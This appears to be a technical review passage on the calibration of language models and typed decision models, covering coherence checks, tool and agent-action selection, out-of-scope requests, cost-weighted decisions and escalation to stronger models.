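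It also does not extend to every language. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, measured the ECE of the top answer for eight model families. LLaMA3's ECE was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in 14 other languages, while Qwen3's was 12.1% and 13.7%. The size of the LLaMA3 gap is doubtful. Its ECE in Chinese was 42%, which would add at least 0.18 to the Brier score, yet the reported Brier score was 0.196. The remaining 0.02 or so seems too small a refinement loss for a model whose confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

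### From tokens to meanings

Calibrated probabilities for answer letters don't help when the model answers in a sentence. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, and next-token training never scores that meaning directly. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains when a model's probabilities over meanings should still be calibrated.

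Nakkiran and colleagues group all the strings that share a meaning, so the model's outputs define a probability vector over meanings. Suppose the top meaning gets 70% probability on each of a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every wording of that answer by 0.64 and rescaling would bring it down to 60% and lower the average log loss by 0.023. They prove that a model is confidence-calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the network to learn.

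Whether this one is easy depends on the answer. A language model can only make the change one token at a time, by multiplying the probability of each candidate token by

0.64g + (1 − g)

where g is the chance that an answer continuing with that token ends up with the top meaning. For "What is the capital of France?", the network can plausibly compute g before the first word. For a long calculation it usually can't, because the final answer depends on steps that the model hasn't written yet.

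The theory predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly, but makes no such prediction for models trained with rewards or for answers that follow written reasoning. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in over 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, with 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even those with under a billion parameters. Many tuned models were overconfident. Base models were underconfident on mathematics with written reasoning, where the most common answer was almost always right but had only a weak plurality of the samples. A system that acts only when 90% of samples agree would send many of these correct answers to a person.

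The theory covers any training with log loss, including tuning on example answers, and a version of Mistral-7B tuned this way did stay better calibrated than one trained on preferences. The theory predicts calibration only on questions like those in the training data. That may explain the damage to calibration that Huang and colleagues measured on exam questions in 42 languages, which are unlike most instruction data. The theorem extends to canonical calibration, but the experiments measured calibration only for the top answer.

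In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) recommend fitting a single temperature to a tuned model's token probabilities before sampling. On three tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this improved calibration over meanings more than fitting a different temperature at each token did. They attribute the difference to the more flexible method adjusting mainly to filler words.

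### Letter probabilities against stated confidence

Terranova, Birch and Ross (November 2026) compared the readouts in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*. They tested 23 base and tuned models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 four-option questions in each of seven languages. Letter probabilities had the lowest ECE, followed by agreement over ten samples, then phrases such as "possibly C", which they converted to probabilities using native speakers' ratings. Stated percentages had the highest ECE, and some were below 25%, even though the highest of four probabilities that sum to 1 must be at least 25%.

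Asking for confidence also made the letter probabilities less well calibrated. Their average ECE was 0.11 with a prompt for only a letter, and 0.28 with a prompt for a letter and a phrase expressing confidence. An operator who wants both letter probabilities and a stated confidence should probably get them in separate calls.

The ranking changed when Terranova and colleagues removed the options and had five tuned models write free answers. The average probability of the answer's tokens had an ECE of 0.537, compared with 0.490 for the phrases. Both are very poor for models that were right about a quarter of the time. Token probabilities in free text mostly reflect how predictable the wording is.

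In Terranova and colleagues' study, tuning made letter probabilities and sample frequencies less calibrated but improved the calibration of stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuning usually made stated confidence less calibrated too. The results probably differ because Terranova's team scored only the answer each model chose, while Sanz-Guerrero's team asked about all four options in turn, including the three wrong ones. On the four-option test, tuned Gemma 3 4B with the chat template had an ECE of 0.71, close to the 0.75 it would have scored by answering "100%" every time. Tuned models also stated confidence 18 percentage points higher, on average, when the prompt presented an answer as their own than when it presented the same answer as the user's.

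### Coherence between questions

A model that answers "100%" for all four options is incoherent as well as overconfident. Probabilities are coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. Someone who accepted 0.50 as a fair price for a ticket on each of three exclusive options would pay 1.50 in total. Exactly one ticket would pay 1, so they would lose 0.50 whatever happened.

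Coherence and calibration are separate properties. Matta and colleagues point out that a model can pass a calibration check while giving high confidence to two incompatible answers. A model that assigns 1/3 to each of three options on every case is coherent, but it is badly calibrated if one option is right 90% of the time.

In one study, a reasoning model from the Qwen family stated its confidence in each of its different answers to a question, and these confidences added up to about 6. The study also compared two-step questions with versions that supplied the answer to the first step. Agreement among 16 samples should be no lower on the easier version, but it was lower for 31% of questions. Part of that must be noise, because if the true agreement were 60% on both versions, chance alone would make the measured agreement lower on the easier one more than 40% of the time.

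Li and colleagues measured the noise and asked enough linked questions to locate the errors. They used 100 sentence pairs, for which the model judges whether the second sentence follows from the first, and 60 medical research questions with passages of evidence. Each item had three possible labels, exactly one of which was correct. For each label, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. A tenth question asked which of the three was correct. They put all ten questions to Jev, the typed decision model introduced earlier, in separate requests, and also to Qwen3.8-27B. The table covers the 480 pairs of statements "the label is X" and "the label is not X", whose probabilities should sum to one.

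| | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B, next token | Qwen3.8-27B, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Pairs off by more than 0.1 | 19% | 67% | 12% |
| "Yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| "No" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Repeating identical requests to Jev produced a noise floor of 0.013, so noise doesn't explain most of the 0.064. Jev's errors were larger when it was uncertain, averaging 0.142 when the probability for "the label is X" was between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 when it was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Qwen's next-token errors were about as large on confident answers as on uncertain ones. Qwen's two readouts erred in opposite directions, so much of the incoherence comes from the readout and not from the model alone.

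Jev's errors remained lower than those of next-token probabilities in several checks. On pairs where the two systems gave similar probabilities to "the label is X", the error was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for next-token probabilities. With labels such as "contradiction" removed, because their negation is a double negative, the errors were 0.057 and 0.385, respectively. But the study has only 160 items, one version of Jev and one language model with its reasoning switched off. It also has no test of harmless rewording. Jev's probabilities for "not X" and "Y or Z", which mean the same here, differed by 0.060 on average, so sensitivity to wording may explain much of Jev's 0.064 error.

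### Building a vector from yes/no questions

When Li and colleagues asked Jev about the three labels one at a time, the probabilities summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than one on 159 of the 160 items. Since exactly one label applies, the average probability per label should be 1/3, but it was 0.380. Detecting this calibration error requires no labelled cases. A check on Jev's answers to "which label applies?" would not reveal it, because those probabilities always sum to one. Qwen's next-token probabilities summed to only 0.71 on average.

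Probabilities that sum to more than 1 distort any rule that adds them up. Suppose a model is asked about three tools in separate questions and gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.34 and 0.20, which sum to 1.14. If a reviewer is right 90% of the time whichever tool is correct, the deferral rule would calculate the reviewer's expected accuracy as 1.14 × 0.9, or about 1.03, and send too many cases to review.

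Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1 but doesn't correct the individual values. Jev's separate answers differed from its "which label applies?" vector by 0.091 per label on average, and by 0.096 after rescaling. Coherence can't show which vector is closer to the truth, so an operator has to compare both with labelled cases. A single question that lists all the options is the better starting point when exactly one can be right, while separate questions are appropriate when a message can call for several tools at once. A threshold fitted to one form of question doesn't carry over to the other, as Jev's developer also warns.

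## Tool selection and agent actions: what has been measured

A typed decision model takes a description of a situation, a question about it, and a list of options that the caller writes for each call. It returns a probability for every option in a single pass, without generating text. TypeSafe AI released the first, Jev, in September 2026. Jev accepts a choice among up to 255 named options, a rating on a scale of 2 to 10 levels, or a yes/no question. Open-weight models with the same interface soon followed, including Laya, a small text encoder, and Kev, a family of adapted Qwen language models. OpenAI added a hosted service called OpenAI Decisions.

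The calling software usually runs the top option if its probability reaches a threshold, and otherwise passes the case to a stronger model or a person. *System One Models for Wireless Decision-Making* (Rahimi, Alemohammad and colleagues, 2026) points out that normalisation only makes the probabilities sum to one, so users still have to measure calibration on each new task.

### Calibration on three kinds of task

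Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, compared eight versions of System One models with four general language models and several trained classifiers. Every model received the same questions, in which each option had a neutral name such as "o1" and a description of its meaning. The workflow test has 2,000 decisions about invoices, security incidents, customer service and agents' logs, with two to five options each. In the intent test, the model must identify which of 150 things a user wants, which is much like choosing among 150 tools. The benchmark also has four social-science tasks, including predicting whether an online discussion will turn into a personal attack.

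The table gives the ECE of the top answer. For the last two models, which are general language models, Rafe and Das used the likelihood of each option's name.

| Model | Workflow | 150 intents | Social science | Social science, after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.251 | 0.038 |
| Kev-9B | 0.087 | 0.377 | 0.138 | 0.029 |
| decider-2b | 0.094 | 0.035 | 0.232 | 0.032 |
| Nimble-9B | 0.057 | 0.069 | 0.285 | 0.031 |
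| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.061 | 0.044 | 0.312 | 0.035 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.244 | 0.058 | 0.409 | 0.071 |

Jev's calibration error on the workflow decisions is close to the lowest that could be measured, since the noise floor for 2,000 such decisions is a little over 0.02. Its error on the social-science tasks was almost eight times as large. It was right on only 58% of those items, and most of the error is probably overconfidence, because a top probability can't fall below 0.5 on the two yes/no tasks. A vendor's calibration figure for one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of calibration on another.

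Kev-9B's error of 0.377 on the intents comes from its stored temperature of 2.30. With the temperature set to 1, the error was 0.051. The model was right 85% of the time, so its top probability at the stored temperature must have averaged about 0.47. The same temperature lowered the error on the social-science tasks from 0.295 to 0.138, and Kev's developer reported an error of 0.042 with it on other data. A fixed temperature flattens the probabilities over a long list of options more than over a short one. On a second test with 77 banking intents, Kev-9B's error was 0.243, although the developer lists that data set among the model's training data.

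A model can also have a low calibration error and still be useless. The multilingual version of Laya had an ECE of 0.031 on the 150 intents, slightly lower than Jev's, but its accuracy was only 0.5%. The option descriptions were too long for its input limit. Its ECE was low because its probabilities were tiny, in line with its accuracy.

Teams with labelled messages can instead train a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the text. One such classifier identified 94.8% of the intents correctly, with an ECE of 0.017, compared with 91.3% and 0.032 for Jev. If the list of tools rarely changes and there are enough labels, a typed decision model may not be the best option.

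### Calibration without separation

On the workflow decisions, Jev had about half the calibration error of Qwen3.6-27B and almost the same accuracy. But a system that tolerates a 5% error rate could automate far fewer decisions with Jev than with Qwen.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Coverage at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.2% | 0.033 | 13% |
| Nimble-9B | 68.5% | 0.057 | 20% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 73.3% | 0.061 | 42% |
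| Gemma-4-31B | 74.2% | 0.244 | 28% |

A model that gives its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero, but its scores are useless for setting a threshold. Suppose another model gives 0.99 to 42% of its answers, of which 95% are right, and 0.65 to the rest, of which 57% are right. Its ECE is higher, at 0.063, but a threshold of 0.9 would automate 42% of the decisions with a 5% error rate.

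Jev's probabilities match its accuracy, but they don't separate right answers from wrong ones as well as Qwen's do. Rafe and Das checked that Jev's rounding to two decimals was not the reason, since Qwen's coverage stayed at 42% after the same rounding. Choosing the thresholds on separate data still left a large gap, with coverage of 17% for Jev and 41% for Qwen. Fitting a temperature would easily reduce Qwen's calibration error, but no temperature can make Jev's probabilities separate right and wrong answers as well as Qwen's do.

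Gemma gave at least 0.999 to the top option on 78% of the workflow decisions, so its ranking depends on tiny differences, such as that between 0.9991 and 0.9999. These differences are large as log-ratios, but a threshold set in steps of 0.01 can't distinguish them. When Rafe and Das chose thresholds by Learn-then-Test, which guarantees the error rate with 90% confidence, Gemma could make no decisions automatically. Under that guarantee, Jev could answer 8% of the workflow decisions and 53% of the intents, compared with 93% of the intents without it. Qwen had the highest guaranteed coverage on the workflow decisions, at 16%.

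A weakness of these workflow results is that the "right" answer to each question is the consensus of three answers from a small language model, so risk means disagreement with that model. A fresh answer from the same model agrees with such a consensus only about 73.5% of the time. Qwen's probabilities may be better at showing where the small model is predictable, and a business may not consider an action safe in those cases.

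On the social-science tasks, temperature scaling reduced Jev's error to 0.038, but coverage at 5% risk was close to zero for every model. Each typed model got at least a fifth of its most confident 10% of answers wrong. Good calibration would at least let an operator see that these tasks should not be automated.

### When no listed option is right

Probabilities over a list of options sum to one even if none of the options fits. In that case, a top probability of 0.9 only means that one option fits much better than the others.

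Rafe and Das tested the models on 600 requests that matched one of the 150 intents and 200 that matched none. They chose each model's threshold to keep the error rate on matching requests near 5%. At these thresholds, Jev answered 92% of the matching requests but also sent 31% of the non-matching ones to a handler. Kev-9B answered only 61% of the matching requests and sent 1.5% of the non-matching ones to a handler.

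If one message in ten matches no tool, about 8% of Jev's actions would be errors, well above the 5% target. Out of 1,000 messages, it would act on 828 that match a tool, getting 39 wrong, and on 31 that match none, for a total of 70 errors in 859 actions. The same calculation for Kev-9B gives an error rate a little over 5%, on far fewer actions.

Adding an "out of scope" option helped some models. Jev chose it for 59% of the unmatched requests, and the share it sent to a handler fell from 31% to 20%. Qwen3.6-27B chose it for 86%, and the share it sent to a handler fell from 17% to under 4%. The smaller open models rarely chose it.

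*TypedBench* found a similar weakness in Jev by removing the correct queue from the options for 54 support tickets. Jev's average top probability fell only from 0.99 to 0.89, whereas Kev-9B's fell from 0.91 to 0.43. When "none of the above" was an option, Jev chose it for 56% of these tickets and Kev-9B for 98%.

Asking a model directly whether any option is right may work better than relying on its top probability. *SO-Arena* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) showed 18 typed models each question both with and without its right option, and used each model's estimate of the probability that the list contained a right answer. The models' scores ranged from near chance to about 0.8, where 1 is perfect. A newer version of Jev did better on this test than the four typed models with the highest overall scores. Both the tasks and the version of Jev differ from those in TypedBench, so the comparison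 only suggests that a separate question about whether any tool fits is worth testing.

### Error relative to the noise floor

TypedBench avoids doubtful labels by generating its own items from explicit rules. For example, a support ticket's priority starts at 0, 1 or 2 depending on the issue's urgency, then rises by one if the customer is angry and by one more if the customer has a gold or enterprise account. Each main test has 500 items. For every calibration error, the benchmark estimates the noise floor from 200 simulated sets of outcomes and reports the ratio of the error to the floor. A calibrated model's ratio averages 1 and can reach about 1.5 by chance.

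Almost every model exceeded its floor on almost every question. Jev's ratio was 2.2 for ticket priority and 4.3 for phishing detection. It was underconfident on all the main questions, with fitted temperatures below 1, but overconfident when classifying harmful requests to a chatbot. Gemma 4 31B, restricted to the option letters, had a ratio of 25 for ticket priority because it was extremely overconfident.

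The ratio shows how clear the evidence of miscalibration is, but not how large the error is. For the urgency of phishing emails, Jev had a ratio of 1.9 and an error of 0.004 on a bin-free version of the measure. For ticket priority, one version of Laya had a lower ratio, 1.3, but an error of 0.049. The floor is very low when a model is nearly certain, so even a trivial error can be several times the floor. The floor also falls as items are added, so the same error on four times as many items would have roughly twice the ratio.

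In one test, TypedBench removed the customer's account type from the tickets, so that two neighbouring priorities fitted equally well. A calibrated model should split its probability between them, but Jev still gave its top choice 0.89 on average. Jev was overconfident on these tickets but underconfident on tickets with all the information, so no single temperature can correct both errors.

### Wording, names and the length of the list

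Jev's accuracy ranged from 71% to 95% depending on how the priority rule was worded, even though every version stated the same rule. The Kev models' accuracy varied by 12 to 18 points. Jev's accuracy was even lower with wordings that the researchers had written to mislead. An operator who sets a threshold with one wording therefore has to check it again after editing the prompt, even if the edit seems harmless.

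Option names can also affect a model's choice. Rafe and Das swapped the names in yes/no questions from the workflow test, so that "yes" labelled the description of a negative answer and "no" labelled the description of a positive one. This changed which description Jev chose in 51% of cases, compared with about 5% for Kev-9B and three other open models. When the names were digits or random letters, fewer than 3% of Jev's choices changed. A model could therefore give a high probability to a tool with a misleading name, even if the tool's description is accurate.

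The order of the options had less effect in SO-Arena. On a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is perfect consistency, 14 of the 18 typed models scored above 0.8 over 12 reorderings, but OpenAI Decisions scored only about 0.7. Models changed their answers much more often on questions they had got wrong in the original order. Asking each question twice with different orders could therefore help detect errors, but it would double the number of model calls.

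The similarity of the options mattered more than the length of the list. In TypedBench, models had to find the one passage stating a particular fact. Jev made no errors with 2 to 255 passages, and its confidence barely changed. In the intent test, its accuracy fell from 99% with 5 options to 91% with 150, probably because many of the 150 intents have similar meanings. Both versions of Laya collapsed in TypedBench before reaching 100 passages. For lists of 11 or more options, Laya uses a stored temperature of 0.10, which multiplies every log-ratio by ten, so it gave many wrong answers probabilities close to 1.

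### When using the whole vector costs more

The TypedBench cost test mentioned earlier used the ticket priorities. Assigning too low a priority cost 2 for each level, and assigning too high a priority cost 1. One policy used the model's top answer, and the other used all the model's probabilities to choose the priority with the lowest expected cost. If the probabilities were accurate, the second policy would do at least as well on average.

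| Model | Median accuracy | ECE / noise floor | Top answer: cost per 10,000 | Whole vector: cost per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 87.4% | 2.2 | 1,080 | 2,300 |
| Kev-9B | 56.5% | 2.8 | 4,780 | 7,960 |
| Kev-4B | 44.6% | 2.8 | 8,980 | 5,000 |
| Kev-0.8B | 28.2% | 2.7 | 13,580 | 9,860 |
| Laya, English | 34.3% | 3.3 | 12,740 | 11,840 |

Using the whole vector more than doubled Jev's cost and nearly halved Kev-4B's. Both differences are larger than chance would explain, even given that the 500 tickets came from only 15 templates.

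Under the cost matrix, moving a ticket up one level reduces the cost by 2 if its true priority is higher and increases it by 1 otherwise. The whole-vector policy therefore moves a ticket up whenever the levels above its current one have a combined probability of more than 1/3.

An underconfident model triggers this rule too often. Suppose a model gives priorities 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35. The expected loss is 0.75 for assigning priority 2 and 0.70 for assigning priority 3, so the policy raises the ticket to priority 3. But suppose the true proportions among tickets given these probabilities are 0.06, 0.90 and 0.04. The actual average loss is then 0.14 for priority 2 and 1.02 for priority 3. Most of the tickets that the policy moved for Jev had the correct priority before the move. Applying Jev's fitted temperature of 0.66 to the probabilities in this example lowers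 that of priority 3 to 0.30, and the ticket stays at priority 2.

Temperature scaling might not fix everything, however. Jev's wrong answers were all one level off, mainly because it treated routine requests as too urgent. We would expect a cost of 1,080 if 10.8% of tickets were rated one level too high and none were rated too low. In that case, almost none of the probability Jev gave to levels above its answer was justified, while some of the probability it gave to lower levels was. Correcting this bias requires a separate intercept for each level, which temperature scaling lacks.

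Kev-4B was also underconfident, with a fitted temperature of 0.50, but its top answers were wrong more than half the time. Many of those tickets evidently belonged at a higher level, so raising doubtful ones was worthwhile. The result depends on how often the correct level is above the top answer when the model gives the higher levels more than 1/3 of the probability, which top-answer error doesn't measure. Kev-4B and Kev-9B had the same ratio of 2.8, yet using the whole vector saved money with Kev-4B and wasted money with Kev-9B.

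The phishing test shows the same problem at low probabilities. In this test, a missed attack counts as much as 20 false alarms. Jev's top answers missed 8 attacks among 500 emails. But Jev gave nearly all legitimate emails a phishing probability above the 4.8% threshold, so the whole-vector policy flagged 498 of the 500. That replaced 8 missed attacks with 241 false alarms and raised the weighted error total from 160 to 241. The difference could be due to chance, and on a larger sample the policy's worse result came from a single email template. Still, a calibration error as small as giving 0.06 instead of 0.01 can make a filter useless by pushing legitimate emails over the threshold.

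TypedBench also reports the Brier score, log loss and, for ordered levels, the ranked probability score, all of which use the whole probability vector. Even the ranked probability score would not have predicted the costs, since it was 0.080 for Kev-9B and 0.087 for Kev-4B. Rafe and Das report Brier scores and log loss in an appendix. Both papers report calibration errors for the top answer only, using "top-label" in the older sense of the term. Neither lists a classwise or canonical error among its measures, so the cost test is the closest either comes to checking decision calibration.

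### When several actions would do

An agent often has more than one right next action. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested 17 fast systems on recorded situations from simulated households, text games, customer service, tool use, web browsing and coding. Fourteen were typed decision models. The other three were language models, for which the researchers used the likelihood each model assigned to each option. Each question listed every permitted action. In the simulators, the researchers counted an action as right if it was the first step of any of the shortest plans, given what the agent had seen so far.

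The calibration error of the top answer was 0.026 for Cygnet, which uses a frozen Gemma model and includes a calibration step, and 0.068 for Jev. Gemma-4-31B was the most accurate fast system overall, but it was overconfident on the next-action questions, where its average top probability was 0.98, its accuracy was 79% and its calibration error was 0.191. Vega-27B was underconfident, with an average top probability of 0.51, an accuracy of 78% and a calibration error of 0.266.

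Some of this underconfidence may come from how a right action is defined. Suppose an agent is looking for a mug and two cupboards are equally good places to look. A sensible model gives each a probability of 0.5, and whichever it opens counts as right. Its top choice is therefore right 100% of the time with a stated probability of 0.5, so the model looks underconfident by 50 points. These probabilities are a reasonable forecast of which cupboard an expert would open, but a poor forecast of whether opening a given cupboard is acceptable. To forecast acceptability, an operator can ask the model a yes/no question about each action, and the resulting probabilities need not sum to one.

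The labels can also be too strict. Li, Krishnan and Padman searched ahead in the simulators and found that between 5% and 42% of a system's "wrong" actions were as good as the labelled ones. This would make a model look more overconfident than it is. But it can't fully explain Gemma's result, because even if 42% of Gemma's errors were actually right, its accuracy would rise only to 88%, ten points below its average confidence.

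In customer service, GPT-6.1, a reasoning model included for comparison, often replied to the customer when the recorded agent had instead made a tool call the customer had just confirmed. The benchmark counts this as an error, but a company might prefer the extra question if the call cancelled a flight. Whether the reply is a mistake depends on how much harm a wrong call would do compared with an unnecessary question, and a list of right actions doesn't include that information.

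SO-Arena partly addresses this problem by scoring complete tasks. In its multi-step web tasks, an agent can take actions in a different order or make a harmless detour if a replay shows that it can still finish. Its tool tasks run in simulators, where each action changes what the agent sees next. Jev scored 97% on the easiest tool tasks and 59% on the hardest, and its scores on web tasks fell from 99% to 41%. SO-Arena's reliability score combines consistency under reordering with recognition of missing answers, so it doesn't measure calibration. JevAny-27B had the highest reliability score of the typed models but ranked eighth of 18 on task performance.

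### From one step to many

If each step is right with probability 0.95 and errors are independent, an agent completes 20 steps without an error 36% of the time. But multiplying the stated probabilities can give the wrong answer even when each one is calibrated. Suppose a model states 0.95 at every step, but gets every step right on the easy half of tasks and 90% of steps right on the hard half. It is perfectly calibrated over single steps, but it completes 56% of 20-step tasks without an error because its errors are concentrated in the hard tasks.

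Adding the steps' error probabilities works better than multiplying their success probabilities, because adding is valid even when the errors aren't independent. If p is the probability that a step is correct, the sum of 1 − p over the steps is the expected number of wrong steps, and the chance of at least one error can't exceed that sum. An agent could keep a running total and ask a person before it passes, say, 0.05. This requires the probabilities to be calibrated on the steps the agent takes, which is a stronger condition than calibration on a fixed test set.

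There is some reason to doubt that this condition holds. When a household task still required searching, Jev's accuracy fell from 72% to 48% once the record of earlier actions was longer than seven steps. Clef's fell from 91% to 55%, while Gemma's stayed between 72% and 82%. Li, Krishnan and Padman report calibration over all next-action questions together, which could hide overconfidence late in a task. Their recorded situations also came from expert programs, some with deliberate mistakes, and not from the models' own earlier choices. A model that makes a mistake may reach situations unlike any in the test. SO-Arena runs complete episodes but doesn't report calibration in its main results, so the two studies together don't show whether one-step calibration holds over a complete episode.

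A wrong step also doesn't always ruin a task. In the household simulator, 86% to 90% of errors added at most one step to the shortest remaining plan. In the cooking games, 20% of errors made the task impossible when the model had misread a fact about the situation, compared with 6% when it had read everything correctly. An agent's confidence threshold should therefore depend on whether it can undo the action. A confidence of 0.6 could be enough for going to the kitchen, while an action that could burn the only ingredient might require 0.99.

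A model may also remain highly confident in a decision after a change that should alter it. In 83 customer-service cases, Li, Krishnan and Padman edited one field in a record so that the company's policy required a different tool call. Jev, Clef, Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B answered every factual question about the edited records correctly but changed the tool call in only 22% to 57% of cases. A model's probabilities for the action therefore need to be checked separately from its understanding of the record.

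### Escalation to a stronger model

Instead of asking a person, software can pass a doubtful case to a stronger model. Rafe and Das give a formula for the resulting accuracy:

accuracy = A₁ + e × Δ

Here A₁ is the first model's accuracy on all cases, e is the share it passes on, and Δ is how much more accurate the second model is on those cases. On the 150 intents, a small model, this-that-model-1.0, was right 86.3% of the time. It passed a quarter of the requests to Jev, which brought the accuracy to 92.7%, so Jev must have been about 26 points more accurate on that quarter. Jev alone was right 91.3% of the time, which is not significantly different from the combination's accuracy, but the combination cost 43% as much.

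That success depended on how well the first model's probabilities separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Its developers had adapted it from a model trained on the same kind of intents. Kev-9B, without such training, sent 56% of requests to the second model, and the combination cost slightly more than Jev alone without being more accurate. On the workflow decisions, this-that-model-1.0 sent on 94% of cases and saved nothing. Rafe and Das chose these thresholds using labelled data. With a fixed threshold of 0.9 and no labels, calibration would matter much more, and Kev-9B would send far too many requests to the second model because its probabilities are flattened.

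Savings also shrink when software sends several questions at once. In TypedBench, a version of Laya answered eight questions about each email and sent its least confident answers to Jev. At a threshold of 0.7, it sent only 34% of the answers, but every email had at least one, so every email still needed a call to Jev. A call with one question cost 41% as much as a call with all eight.

When mistakes are expensive, the price of a stronger model may be a minor concern. In the agent study, GPT-6.1 was right on 88.4% of situations and Jev on 76.3%. Jev cost 13 cents per 1,000 situations and GPT-6.1 about 73 times as much. For every 1,000 situations, GPT-6.1 therefore made 121 fewer errors for a little over nine dollars more, or about eight cents per avoided error. If a wrong refund costs 20 euros, the price of using GPT-6.1 for every refund is easy to justify. Delay may be the bigger obstacle,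 since GPT-6.1 took a median of 2.3 seconds and Jev 0.2.

Sometimes a second request to the same model improves accuracy. Li, Krishnan and Padman built situations in which an agent had to apply an ordered list of rules to facts scattered through a record. Jev chose the right action 79% of the time. When its top probability was below 0.7, the software asked again and included Jev's answers to separate questions about the facts. This raised accuracy to 93% and required a second request in 38% of cases. On ordinary benchmark situations, including Jev's answers every time raised accuracy by only two points.

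Escalation works best when the second model makes different mistakes from the first. Li, Krishnan and Padman found 141 situations in which all 14 of the more accurate fast systems read every tested fact correctly and still chose a wrong action. If the systems' errors had been unrelated, the expected number of such situations would have been zero. Passing one of these cases to another of the 14 systems would have added cost without correcting the error. Even GPT-6.1 was right on only 40% of them.
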